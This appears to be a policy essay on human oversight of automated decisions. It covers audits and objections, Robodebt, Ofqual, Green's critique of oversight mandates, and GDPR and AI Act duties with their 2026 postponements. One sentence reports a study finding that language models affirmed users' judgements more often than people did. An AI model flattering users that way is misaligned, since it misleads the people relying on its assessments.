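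An organisation can offer such a hearing without checking every case. Suppose a benefits agency makes 100,000 automated decisions a year, of which 5,000 are wrong. Staff would need 5,000 hours to check each decision for three minutes. The agency could instead use those hours to hear objections. If one in five people with a wrong decision objects, and one in a hundred people with a correct one, there will be 1,950 objections, and staff can spend about two and a half hours on each. Just over half of these cases will contain an error, compared with 5% of all decisions, so staff will no longer be searching for rare errors. Objectors can also supply facts that the system never had.

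However, 4,000 wrong decisions would still stand. Some people do not know that the decision was automated, others lack the time or documents to object, and those who gain from an error rarely complain. A hearing would also come too late for a family that needs this month's rent. Objections are a good reason to employ people who can reverse decisions, but the agency still needs a way to find errors that nobody reports.

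### Aims and facts that the system leaves out

A supervisor, like the hotline workers in Allegheny County, may have good reason to set aside an accurate score because of something it leaves out. But supervisors may also use their discretion for aims that the people affected would not share.

The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals who made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An employer that wants fair decisions therefore cannot assume that supervisors will correct a system's unfair recommendations.

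An organisation that can state an aim clearly can usually build it into the system or write a rule that applies to everyone. Supervisors add more when they come across a fact that no rule covers. They should record that fact, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an exception was humane or a case of favouritism.

### A fault that repeats

A program can make the same mistake in every case it handles, whereas clerks working by hand make different mistakes from one another. Australia's Robodebt scheme often spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. In 2021, the judge who approved a settlement over the scheme put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people.

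Even supervisors who miss most errors can help to stop such a fault. Suppose a supervisor who meets it has a 10% chance of noticing it, and a 10% chance of reporting it after noticing. The probability that at least one report arrives after n cases is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63% after 100 cases and 95% after 300. These supervisors would correct only a tenth of the errors in front of them and still reveal the fault fairly early. But somebody has to read the reports and act on them. The calculation also assumes that each case gives a fresh chance of discovery. If a program gives slightly low scores to one ethnic group, every single score may look reasonable, and thousands of separate reviews may not expose the pattern.

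### Supervising the system instead of each decision

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report before it affects the patient. In the systemic layer, developers look at results from many patients and retrain or redesign the tool. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties, for example by ordering retraining in response to patients' reports. Developers and compliance officers can detect patterns that can't be seen in any single case.

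Auditors do not need to examine every case to track an error rate. If a system is normally wrong in 5% of cases, a random sample of 400 will contain about 20 errors, and more than 30 only about once in a hundred samples. If the error rate doubles, the sample will contain about 40, which is hard to miss. But if the system is wrong about everyone in a group that makes up 1% of the population, the sample will include only about four of them, and the total will rise to about 24. To find that fault, auditors have to sample the group separately. The EDPS recommends samples that cover different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also warns that sampling usually finds errors after the decisions have taken effect, and that people whose cases are not sampled may never learn of errors in them.

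Auditors should examine the supervisors too. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Officers may have rarely thought about the recommendations, but, as with users' approvals of Claude Code's commands, a high rate alone is weak evidence of that. Airports have a better test, called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. The screener immediately learns whether they caught the weapon. The airport can measure what share of these weapons its screeners detect, and the screeners see more threats than they would otherwise.

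None of this prevents harm unless someone can suspend the system. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. According to the EDPS, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and an external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Public protests followed, and the government abandoned the algorithm's grades four days after publishing the A-level results. The government could do this because the teachers' predictions already existed. A hospital whose radiologists could no longer read scans without an automated tool would find it much harder to switch the tool off.

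### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green (2021; final version 2022) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and argued that they have two flaws. First, people cannot provide the oversight that the policies require. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm these algorithms cause.

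In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, although its maker kept the method secret. The court relied partly on judges to use their own discretion in weighing the scores. If judges cannot reliably tell when a score is wrong, that discretion gives defendants less protection than the court assumed.

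At present, a law can require human oversight on the assumption that it works. Green proposes to move the main duty from the individual supervisor to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

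The EDPS supports much of this argument. Its 2025 paper rejects twelve common assumptions about oversight and gives an example of each one failing. Five of these assumptions directly concern whether a supervisor protects people or only appears to.

| Assumption | Case in which it failed |
|---|---|
| A decision is not automated if a person makes it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a program's reoffending scores |
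| Supervisors have the authority to decide | Ofqual's advisory group could not change how it used the grading algorithm |
| Supervisors know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked training in using a domestic-violence risk score |
| Supervisors have suitable intentions | Robodebt staff worked to targets for the number of debt notices |
| Supervisors can make up for a flawed system | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology |

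These cases show that the assumptions can be wrong, but the EDPS chose them as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. The EDPS also recommends public evaluation and approval before an organisation deploys a system, and bans on systems that violate fundamental rights.

Green's conclusion that people cannot oversee algorithms is too sweeping, given the evidence on overrides. The Allegheny workers often noticed when a software fault had produced a wrong score. This evidence weakens Green's proposed remedy less, because a county with such evidence could present it and keep its workers in place.

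In-Mind's article agrees that there is little evidence that oversight reduces risk, and calls rules like the AI Act's "at best, empirically naïve". But it objects that such rules overlook other things oversight could provide, such as a chance to contest a decision. It also partly supports the claim about legitimacy. Many studies have found that people are more comfortable with AI in sensitive areas when a human is involved, possibly even when the human changes nothing. However, those studies measure attitudes and do not show that agencies would have rejected bad algorithms without an oversight rule.

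*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) attributes problems with oversight to working relationships. Supervisors learn to judge an AI system by talking to colleagues, its developers and the people it affects, and Banks expects AI to displace some of those conversations. The essay cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did. On this view, a regulator who examines only the supervisor and the interface will miss much of what makes oversight good or bad. The theory is plausible, but Banks does not test whether better relationships lead supervisors to correct more errors.

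Institutions can also fail at the task Green gives them. Australian officials received legal advice in 2014 that cast doubt on averaging incomes, and the government introduced Robodebt anyway. Public review might have exposed this, but a legislature can also approve a bad system because it is popular. Approval also takes time. If a new tool would prevent ten serious errors a month, 60 avoidable errors would happen during a six-month review, and developers may have replaced the tool by the time the review ends. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems. Anyone who agrees would be reluctant to add an approval stage. Green's proposal is most attractive where the government has great power over people who cannot go elsewhere, as with welfare and bail, and where a delay does little harm.

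### What European law requires

The EU's main data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision, such as the refusal of a loan, that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by law or is one the person has explicitly agreed to. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

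Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies an incentive to add nominal supervision. If a bank could escape the article by having an employee click "approve" on every automated refusal, applicants would have fewer rights than with no supervisor at all. Guidance from European regulators therefore requires supervision to be more than a "token gesture" and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole by ruling, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

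Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor how the system works, and to suspend it if it appears to present a risk.

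Article 14 of the Act also names automation bias, requiring that supervisors be able to remain aware of a possible tendency to rely too much on the output. Awareness is a weak remedy, since training about automation bias did not reduce omission errors in Skitka and Mosier's experiment. The article has no matching warning about rejecting correct advice, so a provider could comply by making supervisors suspicious of the output and increase wrong overrides.

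The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If their errors are unrelated and each would wrongly confirm one false match in five, both will confirm only one in 25. However, requiring both to agree also means rejecting more true matches. If each recognises 90% of them, both will confirm only 81%.

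Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 4: measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Applies, in a weaker form than before |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as hiring and credit | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
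| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system | Not itself postponed, but depends on a definition of "high-risk" that is |

The Act's rules do not cover high-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply, unless the design of those systems later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A company could therefore install a hiring program in November 2027 and run it unchanged for years without being subject to the Act's oversight duties.

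One reason for the delay is that technical standards are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies had by then published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard defining effective oversight. Raposo considers the amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they changed the dates and left the substance largely unchanged.

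Article 22 may change too. The European Commission proposed loosening it in November 2025, but an early draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to have dropped this change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October. The Council still had to negotiate with the Parliament, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing wording remains law.

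### What would show that an oversight duty works

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) sees an urgent need for standard ways to measure oversight. Counting reviews is not enough, because an organisation can review every case without changing any outcome. The right measure depends on the purpose of the duty to oversee.

| Purpose | What to measure | Result that would count against the duty |
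|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Harm with and without supervisors in similar cases | Wrong overrides do more harm than corrections prevent |
| Answering for decisions | Whether supervisors had the time, information and authority to decide otherwise | Supervisors take the blame for outcomes they could not change |
| Hearing objections | Share of all wrong decisions that objections reverse, and how quickly | A random audit finds many errors that nobody contested |
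| Serving omitted aims | Recorded reasons for overrides | Similar cases end differently for no stated reason |
| Stopping repeated faults | Number of people harmed before someone suspends the system | Supervisors miss planted faults, or managers ignore their reports |

The success rate of objections can mislead an agency about how many of its wrong decisions get corrected. In the benefits agency, just over half of the objections concern real errors, so just over half will succeed if reviewers judge them perfectly. Yet the procedure leaves 80% of the wrong decisions in place, which the agency can discover only by auditing people who did not object.

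The most convincing evidence would come from introducing a duty to supervise in some offices before others, in random order, and comparing the harm to the people they serve. This works for frequent errors such as wrongly refused benefits. Disasters are too rare to study this way, so organisations would have to plant errors, as airports do. If supervisors catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%, provided the planted errors resemble real ones. The organisation also has to count how many correct answers the supervisors override.

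Because the AI Act's dates are staggered, researchers can also compare high-risk systems that come under Article 14 in December 2027 with older ones that do not, but this comparison is weaker. Companies can choose when to launch or redesign a system, so the two groups will differ in other ways. Researchers could adjust for some of those differences if they knew each system's earlier error rate, but regulators would have to start collecting error rates before Article 14 applies.
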